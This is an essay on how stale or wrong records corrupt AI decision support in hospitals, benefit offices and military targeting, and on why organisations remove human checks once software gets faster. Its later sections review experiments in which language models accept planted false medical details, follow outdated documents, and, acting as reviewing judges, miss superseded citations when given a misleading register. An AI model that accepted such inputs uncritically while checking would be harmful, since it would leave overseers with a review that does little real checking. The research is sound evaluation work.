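# Stale and wrong inputs in AI decision support, and the human checks that organisations remove for speed

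## Decision-support systems and the records they depend on

A decision-support system is software that turns records into a recommendation, ranking or draft that a person or organisation acts on. Hospitals use these systems to warn doctors about dangerous prescriptions, lenders to score applicants, benefit offices to calculate what a household should receive, and armed forces to find and rank targets. The records are stored descriptions of people, buildings, incomes or events that a person or instrument made earlier, sometimes decades earlier.

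Only some of this software is artificial intelligence. The Red Cross's definition, in the ICRC's *Algorithms of war* (2023), covers tools that use AI to display or analyse data in war and, in some cases, to make recommendations or predictions. A hospital's allergy checker can be much simpler. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) reviews such checkers, from the documenting and coding of an allergy through to the rules and the alert. A rule can be little more than a table of which drugs belong to which family. Neural networks and lookup tables share a weakness, because both start from whatever record they receive.

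### From record to action

Ellen Marsh, an invented patient, was nine in 1994 when she took penicillin for a throat infection and came out in hives within minutes. Her doctor correctly recorded a penicillin allergy.

The clinic later moved its paper files onto a computer, where the entry was a single line with the drug and the word "allergy" but no description of what had happened. *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* (2025) reports that most electronic records make the details of the reaction optional, and that 30 to 50 percent of allergy entries lack the information a doctor would need to judge the risk.

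In 2026 Ms Marsh arrives in hospital with pneumonia, and a doctor orders amoxicillin. The software checks her record, which lists a penicillin allergy, and identifies amoxicillin as a type of penicillin. It displays an alert suggesting a different antibiotic, and the doctor accepts the change. A pharmacist checks the new drug's dose against her kidney function and releases it, and a nurse gives it to her.

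Everybody did their job and the software worked as intended, but Ms Marsh's record lists an allergy she lost years ago. As Bakor and Ramírez (2026) explain in *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation*, many patients with such an entry turn out to tolerate the drug when properly evaluated, probably because sensitivity fades with time. Because of the old entry, she misses the first-choice treatment and may get a less effective one.

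Military software works the same way but draws on many more sources. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington research institute, describes the US military's main platform for intelligence and targeting. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone video. A user selects the box, an algorithm proposes and ranks the available weapons, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The same user can then order the strike and watch its effects on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine systems.

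Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the programme behind the platform, said that people once spent about 97 percent of their time getting the data together. His figure is a recollection, not a measurement, but it shows where time was saved. Retrieval and analysis got faster, but that does not change when somebody last looked at an entry in a stored list.

### Input errors and processing errors

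An input error is a fault already in the record when the system receives it. A processing error is a mistake that the person or software makes in analysing the record, even if the record is correct. If the hospital's table had left amoxicillin out of the penicillin family, that would have been a processing error.

The reasoning in Ms Marsh's case was that she is allergic to penicillins and amoxicillin is a penicillin, so she should not have amoxicillin. The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is wrong because she stopped being allergic at some point between 1994 and 2026. Logicians call such an argument valid but unsound. Better reasoning from the same premises would not correct the error.

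Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a day, 50 of the records are false, and a false record always leads to a wrong recommendation. If the software also mishandles 10 percent of the 950 true records, it makes 145 wrong recommendations a day (50 + 95), about a third of them because of bad records. A better version that mishandles only 1 percent makes about 60 wrong recommendations, but 50 of those come from bad records. Improving the software alone cannot raise accuracy above 95 percent. If the new version also handles ten times as many cases a day, from records of the same quality, the organisation receives 500 recommendations a day based on false records instead of 50.

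Some false records do no harm, and software that can check a second source can sometimes detect a conflict. But speed is still a concern. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that, in his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that simply copies current military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

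People can easily mistake a check on a system's processing for a check on its input. CSIS reports that users of the Maven platform validate the labels that AI puts on images, and argues that the platform can therefore speed up targeting without a loss of rigour. But an analyst who confirms that a yellow box surrounds a lorry has checked only the processing, not whether the building behind the lorry still belongs to an army.

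Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculating engines in nineteenth-century England, recalled that a member of each House of Parliament had asked him whether right answers would come out if someone put wrong figures into the machine. He could not understand what confusion of ideas might lead to such a question. But the question can be read more charitably, because an office can start with wrong figures and still get right answers if its staff check and correct them before running the machine, which cannot correct them itself.

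The phrase "garbage in, garbage out" was in print by 10 November 1957, in an Indiana newspaper's article on army mathematicians. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, 'Garbage In, Garbage Out'?* also identifies the article as an early printing. In the text reproduced in Word Histories' *'garbage in, garbage out'* (2022), the army programmer William Mellin was talking about sloppy programming, which is a processing error. By October 1961 a Virginia newspaper was using the phrase for the quality of the information that people fed into a machine, which is the usual sense today. Two months later a Los Angeles Times reader, W. E. Patton, complained that data-processing people had coined "Gigo" to defend their position, when a proper system would have controls on input, processing and output alike. A 1969 congressional report, displayed in the National Library of Medicine's digital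 gallery, warned lay readers against taking the acronym to mean "Garbage in, gospel out".

### Four kinds of bad input

A stale record is one that was true when somebody made it but has since become false, such as an online map entry for a café that has closed. Records go stale at very different speeds. A date of birth never does, an address might last ten years, and a blood-pressure reading can be out of date within the hour. Without a date, a stale entry looks the same as a fresh one. Bakor and Ramírez note that antibiotic allergy entries can stem from reactions many years ago and persist without anyone reassessing them.

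Other records are wrong from the day they are entered. A gym receptionist might type a member's birth year as 1958 instead of 1985. In medicine, the mistake is often one of judgement. Clinicians frequently record a drug's predictable side effect, such as an upset stomach, as an allergy. Checking the age of an entry does not catch these errors.

A record can also be accurate but stored in the wrong person's file. If a patient's laboratory result goes into the file of another patient with the same surname, it makes that patient's record wrong and leaves the first patient's record incomplete.

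The last kind is the most frustrating, because somebody in the organisation already has the right answer. A customer tells her bank that she has moved, but the bank's insurance arm keeps writing to the old address because the correction is in a system that the decision-support software does not read. The same gap appears in press accounts of the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had logged the site's changes in a tool with no link to the official target database.

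At a Madrid hospital, Bakor and Ramírez compared the allergy records of 223 patients in two systems that do not synchronise automatically, the hospital's own and the one that family doctors use. For 94 patients the allergy appeared only in the hospital system, and for 36 only in the family doctors' system. Another 88 had an entry in both, but for 12 of them the two systems listed entirely different allergies. For the remaining 5, the only mention was in free-text notes, which may never set off an alert. So at most 76 of the 223 patients, about a third, had entries in the two systems that agreed even in part.

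The study also gives a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of −0.25, which at face value is worse than chance. This figure deserves less weight than the counts because the study included only patients with an allergy on record, which left out almost everyone for whom both systems would have shown no allergy.

It is less clear how much harm the discrepancies caused. One patient with a history of hypersensitivity received amoxicillin and went into anaphylactic shock, a life-threatening allergic reaction. Nobody had entered the allergy in the electronic record, so no alert appeared. Bakor and Ramírez did not find enough evidence to link the discrepancies to other injuries.

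The four kinds overlap. Suppose another hospital gave Ms Marsh amoxicillin in 2021 without a reaction, and a nurse wrote this in the notes. Her allergy entry would then be stale, and the correction would be in notes that do not update the allergy list.

### Checks that can catch them

Validation at entry checks a record when somebody creates it. A form can reject an adult weight of 7 kilograms, require a second identifier such as a date of birth, or require a description of the reaction before it accepts an allergy. These checks take little effort and catch many slips, including some records that are about to go into the wrong file. They cannot catch stale records, which were correct when entered, and they also miss plausible mistakes, such as a birth year wrongly entered as 1958.

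Re-validation means using evidence newer than a record to confirm that the record is still true before acting on it. For Ms Marsh, somebody would ask what happened in 1994 and whether she has taken any penicillin since, and might then arrange a test. European guidelines of 2026, which Bakor and Ramírez summarise, recommend a similar process of taking a structured history, assessing risk, testing further where needed, and removing entries that prove inaccurate. Rereading the 1994 entry would not re-validate it, because that provides no newer evidence. US targeting doctrine includes a step called target vetting, which tests whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. This step could serve as re-validation, but The Decoder describes it as optional.

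In an independent review, a second person reaches their own judgement on the case. The reviewer can often catch processing errors from the file alone. To catch an input error, they need an independent source, which is evidence that does not come from the record under review and so does not share its errors. The pharmacist in Ms Marsh's case was careful and competent but worked from the same allergy list as the software.

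American medical-device law relies on a form of this check. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the FDA, the US drug and device regulator, is guidance on a 2016 statute that excludes certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the criteria, one of which is that the software should enable professionals to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation. A summary in the National Law Review adds that the inputs and the quality of the data should be described. This helps, but "independently" here means independently of the software's conclusion. A doctor who looks up the basis for Ms Marsh's alert will find a penicillin allergy from 1994, which will look sound unless the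 screen shows the year and so gives the doctor a reason to ask questions.

Finally, an organisation can give the power to stop a case to someone whose own performance does not depend on how many cases are handled in a given time. Military lawyers can play something like this role. They scrutinise US Central Command's list of targets, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. This power is most useful when everyone else has a reason to keep going. It still depends on accurate evidence, because a lawyer whose file describes a school as a military compound has no reason to stop the strike.

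An error that one person notices stays in the record for the next person unless someone corrects it. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) considers software that would suggest downgrading a recorded allergy after a patient has taken amoxicillin without trouble, and treats permission to change the entry as a question of governance as much as technology.

All of these checks take time and money, and organisations drop them for many reasons unrelated to software, such as a budget cut or an unfilled vacancy. Removing a check because the software has improved is harder to understand, since better processing does not correct false records. In the example of the 1,000 cases, bad records caused a third of the wrong recommendations before the upgrade and most of them after it. On those numbers, a check on the records should be worth at least as much after the upgrade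 as before.

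## Why a faster step makes other checks look unnecessary

Suppose ten people work in a council office that decides applications for housing support. For each application, one person spends 60 minutes assembling the case: finding the applicant's income, rent and household records and working out what she should receive. A colleague then spends 15 minutes checking it. Each case therefore takes 75 minutes of staff time. If all ten people work eight hours, they have 4,800 minutes a day, which is enough to decide 64 cases.

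The council then buys an AI system that cuts assembly to one minute of staff time. The check still takes 15 minutes, but its share of the work on a case rises from 20 percent to 94 percent (15 minutes out of 16). The office decides 300 cases a day, and without the check it could decide 4,800.

This increases what the office would gain by cutting the check. In the old process, cutting it would have raised output from 64 cases a day to 80, but now it would raise output from 300 to 4,800. A manager who would never have given up the check to handle a quarter more cases may be willing to do so to handle sixteen times as many.

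Now add errors. Suppose 2 percent of the records are wrong when they reach the office. The staff made processing errors in 3 percent of cases, and the AI makes them in 0.3 percent. The check catches 80 percent of both input errors and processing errors. (These sums ignore the rare case that has both.)

| How the office works | Cases a day | Faulty cases before any check | Wrong decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
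| Staff assemble, staff check | 64 | 5% | about 0.6 |
| AI assembles, staff check | 300 | 2.3% | about 1.4 |
| AI assembles, no check | 4,800 | 2.3% | about 110 |

With the check in place, the AI is a clear improvement. An applicant's chance of getting a wrong decision falls from 1 percent to under half a percent, and the office makes more wrong decisions a day only because it decides far more cases. Without the check, the chance of a wrong decision rises to 2.3 percent, and the office makes about 170 times as many wrong decisions a day as it did before it used the AI.

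### Why the check seems to find so little

A reviewer who does nothing else can check 32 cases a day, or 160 in a five-day week. Before the organisation introduced the AI, she found about six faults a week, nearly four of them processing errors and the rest input errors. She still finds two or three input errors a week, but only one processing error about every two and a half weeks. Her total has fallen by more than half, although she is as good at her job as before.

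The check looks less useful because the AI has removed most of the errors the check used to catch. Input errors made up 40 percent of the faults in the old process and make up 87 percent now.

Her manager may see an even steeper fall. The easy way to test the software is to compare its answer with the records it received. On that test, a case with a false income figure and correct arithmetic counts as a success, so the manager's report shows an error rate of 0.3 percent. If the false figure is ever discovered, it is months later in an appeal, and the appeals team may never tell the people who monitor the software. A high success rate on routine cases also does not show whether the remaining cases take more work than average, a point that *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews, makes about cost.

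The 80 percent catch rate is generous for input errors, because the reviewer would have to phone an employer or look at a recent payslip to catch that many. She would also have to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept the machine's output instead of looking for evidence herself.

### Deming's rule for when to inspect

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician and one of the founders of modern quality control, worked out when a factory should inspect the parts it buys. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives the rule from his book *Out of the Crisis*. Call the share of faulty parts p, the cost of inspecting one part k1, and the cost of repairing a finished product that has a faulty part in it k2. Inspecting every part costs k1 per part. Inspecting none costs p × k2 per part on average. (The factory has to replace a faulty part either way, so that cost cancels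 out.) Inspecting everything is therefore cheaper when

p > k1 / k2

and below that ratio the cheapest policy is to inspect nothing.

Deming gives one example where checking everything wasted money and another where it saved money. A television maker spent 30 cents testing each circuit, and a faulty one cost $30 to repair later, so the break-even fault rate was 1 percent. Only 0.015 percent of the circuits were faulty, but the company tested them all and wasted nearly $18 on every set. In a department store, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even error rate was 0.05 percent. One transaction in a thousand, or 0.1 percent, was wrong, so it paid to check them all. The store is more like a decision-support system than the factory is, because its staff passed paperwork from desk to desk.

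Suppose that in the council office, 15 minutes of checking costs $15 and a wrong decision costs $1,500, including the harm to the applicant. Checking is then worth the money if more than 1 percent of cases are wrong. The manager sees an error rate of 0.3 percent and calculates that the office spends $1,500 per 100 cases to prevent $450 of damage, so she drops the check. But 2.3 percent of cases are actually wrong, and the damage is $3,450 per 100 cases. Her decision rule was sound, but she applied it to the wrong error rate, which is itself an input error.

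Deming's rule assumes that inspection finds every fault, but this check misses one in five. It therefore prevents $2,760 of damage per 100 cases, not $3,450, so the threshold rises to 1.25 percent (1 percent divided by 0.8), which is still well below 2.3 percent. *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections*, a letter in the journal *Operations Research*, also develops a decision rule from the penalty for a failure and the chance of detecting it.

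If the reviewer only rereads the file, though, the manager is right to cancel the check. Rereading might still catch 80 percent of the processing errors, but it would catch none of the input errors, so it would prevent $360 of damage per 100 cases at a cost of $1,500 and would no longer be worth the 15 minutes. The office still needs a check on its records, and it would be sensible to spend those minutes comparing them with evidence from outside the file. The danger is that the manager will cancel the weak check and count the time as a saving instead.

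Two of Deming's assumptions about a factory do not hold in an office. He assumed that somebody tests the finished product before it leaves, so a bad circuit shows up as a television that does not work, but a letter with a wrong housing decision looks like any other letter. He also assumed that the share of faults, p, is stable. SPC for Excel warns that even a firm with good reason to stop inspecting must sample enough to know that this share has not changed. The rate at which records go stale can change with a new tax year or a wave of redundancies, and an office that drops its check altogether no longer measures p.

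The cost of a failure is harder to estimate than the cost of a check. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls the formula "logically unimpeachable" but says the cost of accepting a faulty part is hard to assess, because most of it is damage to the firm's reputation. In public services and medicine, people outside the organisation bear much of the cost. If the council counts only the $150 it spends on reopening a case, the threshold rises to 10 percent, and even a manager who knows the true error rate will drop the check.

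The rule also treats the checker's wages as the only cost of the check. If thousands of applicants are waiting, 15 minutes of checking also means 15 fewer decisions. On the numbers above, dropping the check adds 4,500 decisions and about 109 errors a day, at a cost of roughly $164,000. So an office that values each extra decision at more than about $36 gains more than it loses by dropping the check. That value could be reasonable when a family is waiting for rent money. A backlog can be a good reason to check less, provided that somebody has counted the input errors first.

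### Why the saved time disappears

An economic model gives a similar result without assuming that any manager has misread a number. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps that a firm can give to people or to AI. When several AI steps run in a row, a person verifies only the last output. Giving a middle step to a person breaks the chain and adds another checkpoint. The firm may therefore give that step to the AI even if a person would do it better, because the saving on checkpoints outweighs the lower chance of success.

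The paper's example is a data scientist who defines a question, finds the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does the middle three steps, the scientist checks only the draft report. Nobody separately checks whether the AI found the right data, which is the step where a stale record would enter. In the model, checking the draft takes the same effort however many steps came before it, so having the AI find the data as well adds no extra checking.

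To test the model, Demirer and colleagues matched lists of work tasks to data on which tasks people already give to AI. They found that AI-run steps cluster far more than they would by chance, and that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. For many occupations, a language model had to supply the order of the tasks, but the clustering also appears in business processes that practitioners had ordered themselves. The clustering fits the theory, but it doesn't show that firms removed checks they used to have, and the data don't measure how often the unchecked steps went wrong.

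Safety researchers have a blunter explanation, which *Going Solid*, an article on hospitals (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005), calls Hirschhorn's law of stretched systems: "every system always operates at its capacity". When an improvement creates some slack, people use it to do more work or to work faster. David Woods's *The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems* presents the same law and adds that the adaptations that keep a system going can make it brittle later if nobody manages them.

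The law predicts that managers in the council office will fill the 59 minutes the AI saves on each case with more cases. Once the office has got used to deciding 300 a day, the check will be the obstacle to the next increase.

"Law" is a strong word for this. Cook starts from the observation that hospitals routinely run at the limit of their capacity. Many hospital staff would recognise that, but it isn't a count of what happened after a large number of improvements. The law also has exceptions. If only 64 people a day apply for housing support, no amount of pressure will raise that number to 4,800.

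Hollnagel described the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off in his 2009 book *The ETTO Principle*. People and organisations have to divide their time and effort between preparing to do something and doing it. They favour thoroughness when safety and quality matter most, and efficiency when output does. They can never maximise both at once, and an activity with too little of either will fail.

Hollnagel's trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness is close to true by definition, since time spent checking one case can't be spent deciding another. He based it on how people adjust their work on ordinary days, not on an experiment, and it has mainly been used to explain events afterwards. Patient Safety Solutions' *ETTO's* (2009), a review of his book for hospital safety staff, describes the trade-off as a regular topic in their teaching on investigating the causes of accidents. The trade-off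 alone cannot predict whether an office will favour speed or checking. Predicting that requires knowing what the managers measure, and the number of decisions a day is much easier to measure than the number based on a false record.

### Rasmussen's account of drift

When dropping a check does harm, people often don't notice and put it back. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains why. He pictures people at work moving around in a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes broke beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. People constantly try small changes in how they do things, which Rasmussen compares to the random movements of molecules in a gas. But management pushes them away from the financial boundary, and their own preference for less effort pushes them away from the workload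 boundary. Both pushes lead towards the safety boundary.

A well-designed system has several defences against an accident, so if somebody breaches one, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. This makes the drift harder to see. Rasmussen concluded that such defences tend to decay over time under constant pressure to save money. Whether one person's shortcut is safe also comes to depend on the shortcuts people are taking in other departments.

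Two teams can each remove a safeguard that the other relies on. Suppose the team that keeps the council office's income records used to confirm a sample of them with employers every year. The team stops because the reviewers catch most mistakes anyway, and the share of wrong records doubles from 2 to 4 percent. While the reviewers' check is still running, wrong decisions rise from 1.4 to 2.6 a day, which a busy office might easily miss. Later the office drops that check because the software is so accurate, and it now makes about 206 wrong decisions a day. The manager who dropped the check would have expected about 14, based on the software's reported error rate.

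Rasmussen's evidence comes mostly from accidents, including the chemical disasters at Flixborough and Bhopal, the nuclear accident at Chernobyl and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. For the ferry, he maps how people in different parts of the business made decisions at different times about cargo, passenger numbers, timetables and docking, each trying to keep costs down. He argues that court reports on these disasters show organisations moving steadily towards an accident under competitive pressure, rather than unrelated mistakes that happened to coincide.

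Courts investigate disasters, so a shipping company that took the same shortcuts and never lost a ferry has no court report. The cases therefore support the claim that drift often comes before a disaster, but we can't use them to work out how often drift leads to one, or how many organisations trimmed their checks and were fine. The picture of a space with boundaries is also a way of thinking, and nobody can use it to measure how far a particular office is from a boundary.

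I find the road-safety research he cites more persuasive on the narrower point that people trade safety gains for something else. It found that drivers adapted to anti-lock brakes in ways that offset some of the benefit, and that something similar happened when planners built separate cycle paths. An office does much the same when it buys more accurate software and then uses the accuracy as a reason to go faster.

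None of these disasters involved AI, and an organisation that drops a check after buying AI may have done so because of a budget cut. Automation is the more likely cause when managers justify removing the check by citing the software's accuracy or how much of the remaining process time the check takes up.

Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns could stop the drift for long, because they work only while someone keeps them going. He preferred to make the boundary visible to the people working near it. "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel," he wrote. In the council's case, that channel shows a figure of 0.3 percent.

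### When the saved time improves the check

The time the AI saves could also go into better checking. Economists who argue this start from Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a product needs many steps, and a failure at any one of them ruins the whole. The economist David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), applied this to automation, arguing that making some steps faster or more reliable "increases the value of the remaining human links".

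Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a single job in *O-Ring Automation*. The worker divides a fixed amount of time among her tasks, and her output is the product of the tasks' qualities. When a machine takes over one task, she spends the time on the others and does them better. They call this the focus mechanism.

*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, in the newsletter aleximas, shows that even a fairly poor machine can raise output by taking over one of a worker's two tasks, because she then does the other twice as well. In its example, the worker has h hours, and each hour she spends on a task adds a to that task's quality. If she splits her time evenly, each task has a quality of ah/2, and output, the product of the two qualities, is (ah/2)². If a machine does one task at quality θ and she spends all her time on the other, output is θ × ah. This is higher than before whenever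 θ is more than ah/4, which is half the quality she used to achieve on the automated task.

Suppose the council still receives only 64 applications a day and keeps all ten staff. With assembly down to a minute, they can spend 74 minutes checking each case. If the longer check catches 95 percent of faults, the office makes one wrong decision about every 14 working days, where it used to make more than one every two days. Alternatively, with a 30-minute check, the office could decide 154 cases a day, more than twice as many as before the AI, and spend twice as long checking each one. A large enough time saving therefore lets an office improve both speed and thoroughness, although Hollnagel is right that nobody can maximise both together.

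In the model, the worker can only spend the time she saves on her remaining tasks, which is part of why its result is optimistic. The council's manager can instead take on more cases or cut staff, since 64 cases at 16 minutes each need little more than two people. Gans accepts in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a 2026 essay, that a lawyer whose routine work disappears may just have less to do, and that firms may then need fewer lawyers.

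According to Gans, the benefit also depends on whether extra attention improves the remaining work. Extra attention probably helps a reviewer find processing errors, but it helps her catch a stale record only if she uses the time to look outside the file.

Some checks are worth removing. Deming thought that "dependence on inspection is hazardous and costly" (quoted in Curious Cat's *Deming Management Concepts*), although he allowed for inspecting everything where safety was at stake. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), he argued for doing the work right the first time to avoid the cost of inspection and repair. Adding inspectors can make things worse, because having several people inspect the same thing dilutes responsibility (Baudin, 2012).

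Baudin's later article gives an example of a check that does almost nothing. A supplier delivers 1,000 parts a day and has sent 3 faulty ones in the last million. With no inspection, the chance that tomorrow's delivery is free of faults is 99.6 percent. Inspecting 260 of the 1,000 parts raises it to 99.7 percent.

The council could be in a similar position if its records were much better. If only 0.1 percent of them were wrong, the AI with no check would get 0.4 percent of cases wrong, while the old process, with its hour of assembly and 15-minute check, would have got about 0.6 percent wrong. Applicants would be better off than before. With an AI this good, whether the office can safely drop the check depends much more on the quality of its records than on the quality of the AI.

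There is little direct evidence of what organisations do with the time AI saves. Gans points to a 2025 working paper by Wei Jiang and colleagues, *AI and the Extended Workday*, on AI exposure and longer working days, which fits the law of stretched systems better than the idea that reviewers become less hurried. But longer hours could include more careful checking. *The Last Human Gate* notes that an organisation may use the hours saved on reviews to take on more projects or move people to other work, but does not measure how often either happens.

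*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes an electric-motor factory that kept its inspection when a robot took over soldering cables from an operator, who also ran a dipping machine and inspected the finished motors. By the paper's estimate, the robot raised the throughput of the soldering stage by 81 to 99 percent. Output for the whole factory would rise by only about 5 percent, because a motor takes some 53 minutes to make and most of that time is spent on other steps. During a trial of just over five hours, the operator's routine inspection caught two badly inserted cables in 324 operations, and fixing both took 94 seconds.

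The factory had little reason to drop the inspection, since that could not have sped up the other stages. In the council office, the check is nearly all that is left, and applications queue behind it. The length of that queue is one of the best guides to what will happen to the check. At 64 applications a day, the argument is about whether to keep the staff. At 4,800, every minute of checking visibly keeps people waiting, while the harm from a false record goes unnoticed unless somebody looks for it.

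Hollnagel argues that if everyone tried to be thorough all the time, productivity would collapse and safety might be no better, as happens when staff protest by following every rule to the letter. He suggests insisting on thoroughness where work passes from one part of a system to another and people know the handover is critical. In the council office, that would mean checking the income record when it enters the AI system, before anyone spends 15 minutes reviewing the calculation based on it.

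## Why models and reviewers miss wrong inputs

An office that stops checking its income records relies on the software, or on whoever still reads the cases, to detect false records. Both sometimes do, but experiments show that they miss many.

### What a confidence score measures

Suppose the council's AI shows a confidence score of 99.7 percent next to each housing decision, because it gets 99.7 percent of its calculations right. The score is accurate, but it is only the chance that the decision is right if the record is true. If a false record always leads to a wrong decision, the overall chance is

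P(decision is right) = P(calculation is right) × P(record is true)

If 2 percent of records are false, the chance that a decision is right is 0.997 × 0.98, or 97.7 percent. For an applicant whose employer closed last month, there might be a one in two chance that her income record is still true, so the decision is about as likely to be wrong as right. The software still shows 99.7 percent for her unless it receives news of the closure.

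A cleverer model helps only if the file contains a clue. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds that the record is stale, after reading the file = odds before reading it × P(this file, if stale) / P(this file, if still true)

Ms Marsh's file has one line with the word "penicillin" and the word "allergy". That line looks the same whether or not she has lost the allergy, so reading it doesn't change the probability that she is still allergic. Suppose nine in ten people with such an old entry can take penicillin. A model that has this figure could sensibly suggest a test, but neither the model nor a doctor can tell from the file whether she is the one in ten who can't take it.

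Even a record that is completely accurate when a decision is made can be out of date by the time the decision takes effect. If the council correctly approves an application on Monday and the applicant starts a new job on Wednesday, the payment that goes out on Friday is wrong. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) treats this as a limit on what any evidence available at the time of a decision can guarantee. It proposes recording what each decision depends on, and reopening the decision if any of those things changes before the decision takes effect.

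Many input errors do leave a clue. A made-up disease conflicts with medical knowledge, and a wrong diagnosis may conflict with the test results on the same page. Most experiments on language models use planted errors like these, so models would probably do worse on a record like Ms Marsh's.

### Models given false details

*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on 300 imaginary patient cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or a medical condition. Each model answered every case under three settings, for a total of 5,400 answers. An answer failed if the model elaborated on the invented detail as though it were real. Failure rates ranged from 50 to 82 percent.

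A prompt designed to reduce these errors cut the average rate at which models accepted the false detail from 66 to 44 percent. For GPT-4o, the best of the six models, the rate fell from 53 to 23 percent. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, made no significant difference.

GPT-4o is now several generations old, so these exact rates are a poor guide to the models on sale today. In a later, larger test published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, Omar and colleagues gave 20 models 3.4 million prompts, according to a summary from the University of Nebraska Medical Center. For part of the test, they added one piece of bad advice to each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) gives the example of a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus whose notes were altered to recommend cold milk.

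Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* reports that the models accepted the false information in about 32 percent of all cases and almost 47 percent of those with discharge summaries. They accepted mistakes in social media posts less often, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). A hospital note usually deserves more trust than a stranger on the internet, but decision-support systems receive most of their input as official records, where the models were most likely to accept errors.

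### Models given out-of-date documents

A stale record was once true, and its wording still looks authoritative. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 questions whose correct answers had changed, covering medicine, law, software and platform rules. For example, doctors used to give beta-blockers routinely after certain heart attacks, but official guidance no longer recommends this so broadly.

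GPT-5.5 had enough medical knowledge to answer 83 of the questions correctly without any documents. When it also received one outdated document, it relied on the document instead and got 74 of those 83 wrong.

Models were also more likely to accept outdated evidence when told to follow the document. With no instruction to trust the document, outdated evidence overturned 30 percent of correct answers from a Llama model and 37 percent from a Qwen model, both open models. When the prompt told them to follow the document, the figures rose to 66 and 75 percent. In the matching tests with current documents, the models followed the evidence 97 to 100 percent of the time. Developers want this behaviour, but it also makes outdated documents more harmful.

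Putting a date on a document does not solve the problem. Ahmed and colleagues asked Llama and Qwen models about 50 pieces of advice twice each, dating one question while the advice still applied and the other after it had lapsed. The models' answers changed only a little. When the text stated when the advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. An expiry date is much more useful to a model than a creation date. But somebody has to know that a record has expired before they can add one, and nobody knows when Ms Marsh's allergy went away.

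Some organisations add a second model to review the first one's answers. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether such a reviewer detects that an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced. They used 48 internet standards whose publisher keeps an official list of replacements. The reviewing model received the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents. They removed any sentence announcing the replacement, so the model had to infer it.

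They then deleted half of the replacements from a register of which documents were still in force, so that it wrongly listed the old versions of 24 documents as current, and gave each model this register. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each model caught.

| Reviewing model | Documents only | With the incomplete register | With the register and a warning that it is incomplete |
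|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Gemini could spot nearly all the outdated citations from the documents, but it accepted nearly all of them once an official-looking line listed them as current. In most of the misses, the models raised no concern. With a complete register they caught almost everything, but a simple lookup in the register would have done the same. Changing the line from "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not reverse the drop in detection.

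The warning worked well for three of the four models, although for Claude the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The warning also brought back false alarms. With it, GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of 48 documents that a newer one had amended but not replaced, the same number as with no register. With the register but no warning, it made none of these mistakes. The warning seems to have made the models ignore the register rather than weigh it more carefully against the documents.

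This test was small and used only one collection of documents, and the companies whose models were tested have since released stronger ones. But a second random choice of deleted replacements gave similar results, and the drop for Gemini and GPT-5.5 is large enough to be hard to attribute to chance. If an office gives its reviewing model the same incomplete register as the first model, the review may add very little checking.

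### Models asked to find errors

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) is the first public test of whether models can find mistakes in clinical notes. Each of its 3,848 texts is either correct or contains one error in a diagnosis, treatment, drug or similar detail. Most come from medical exam questions, and 488 are real notes from three American hospital systems.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best model, correctly judged whether a note contained an error 70 percent of the time. Two doctors scored 80 and 72 percent on a subset of the notes. OpenAI's o1-preview found 97 percent of the wrong diagnoses, more than either doctor, but it also flagged so many correct notes that its overall accuracy was only 67 percent.

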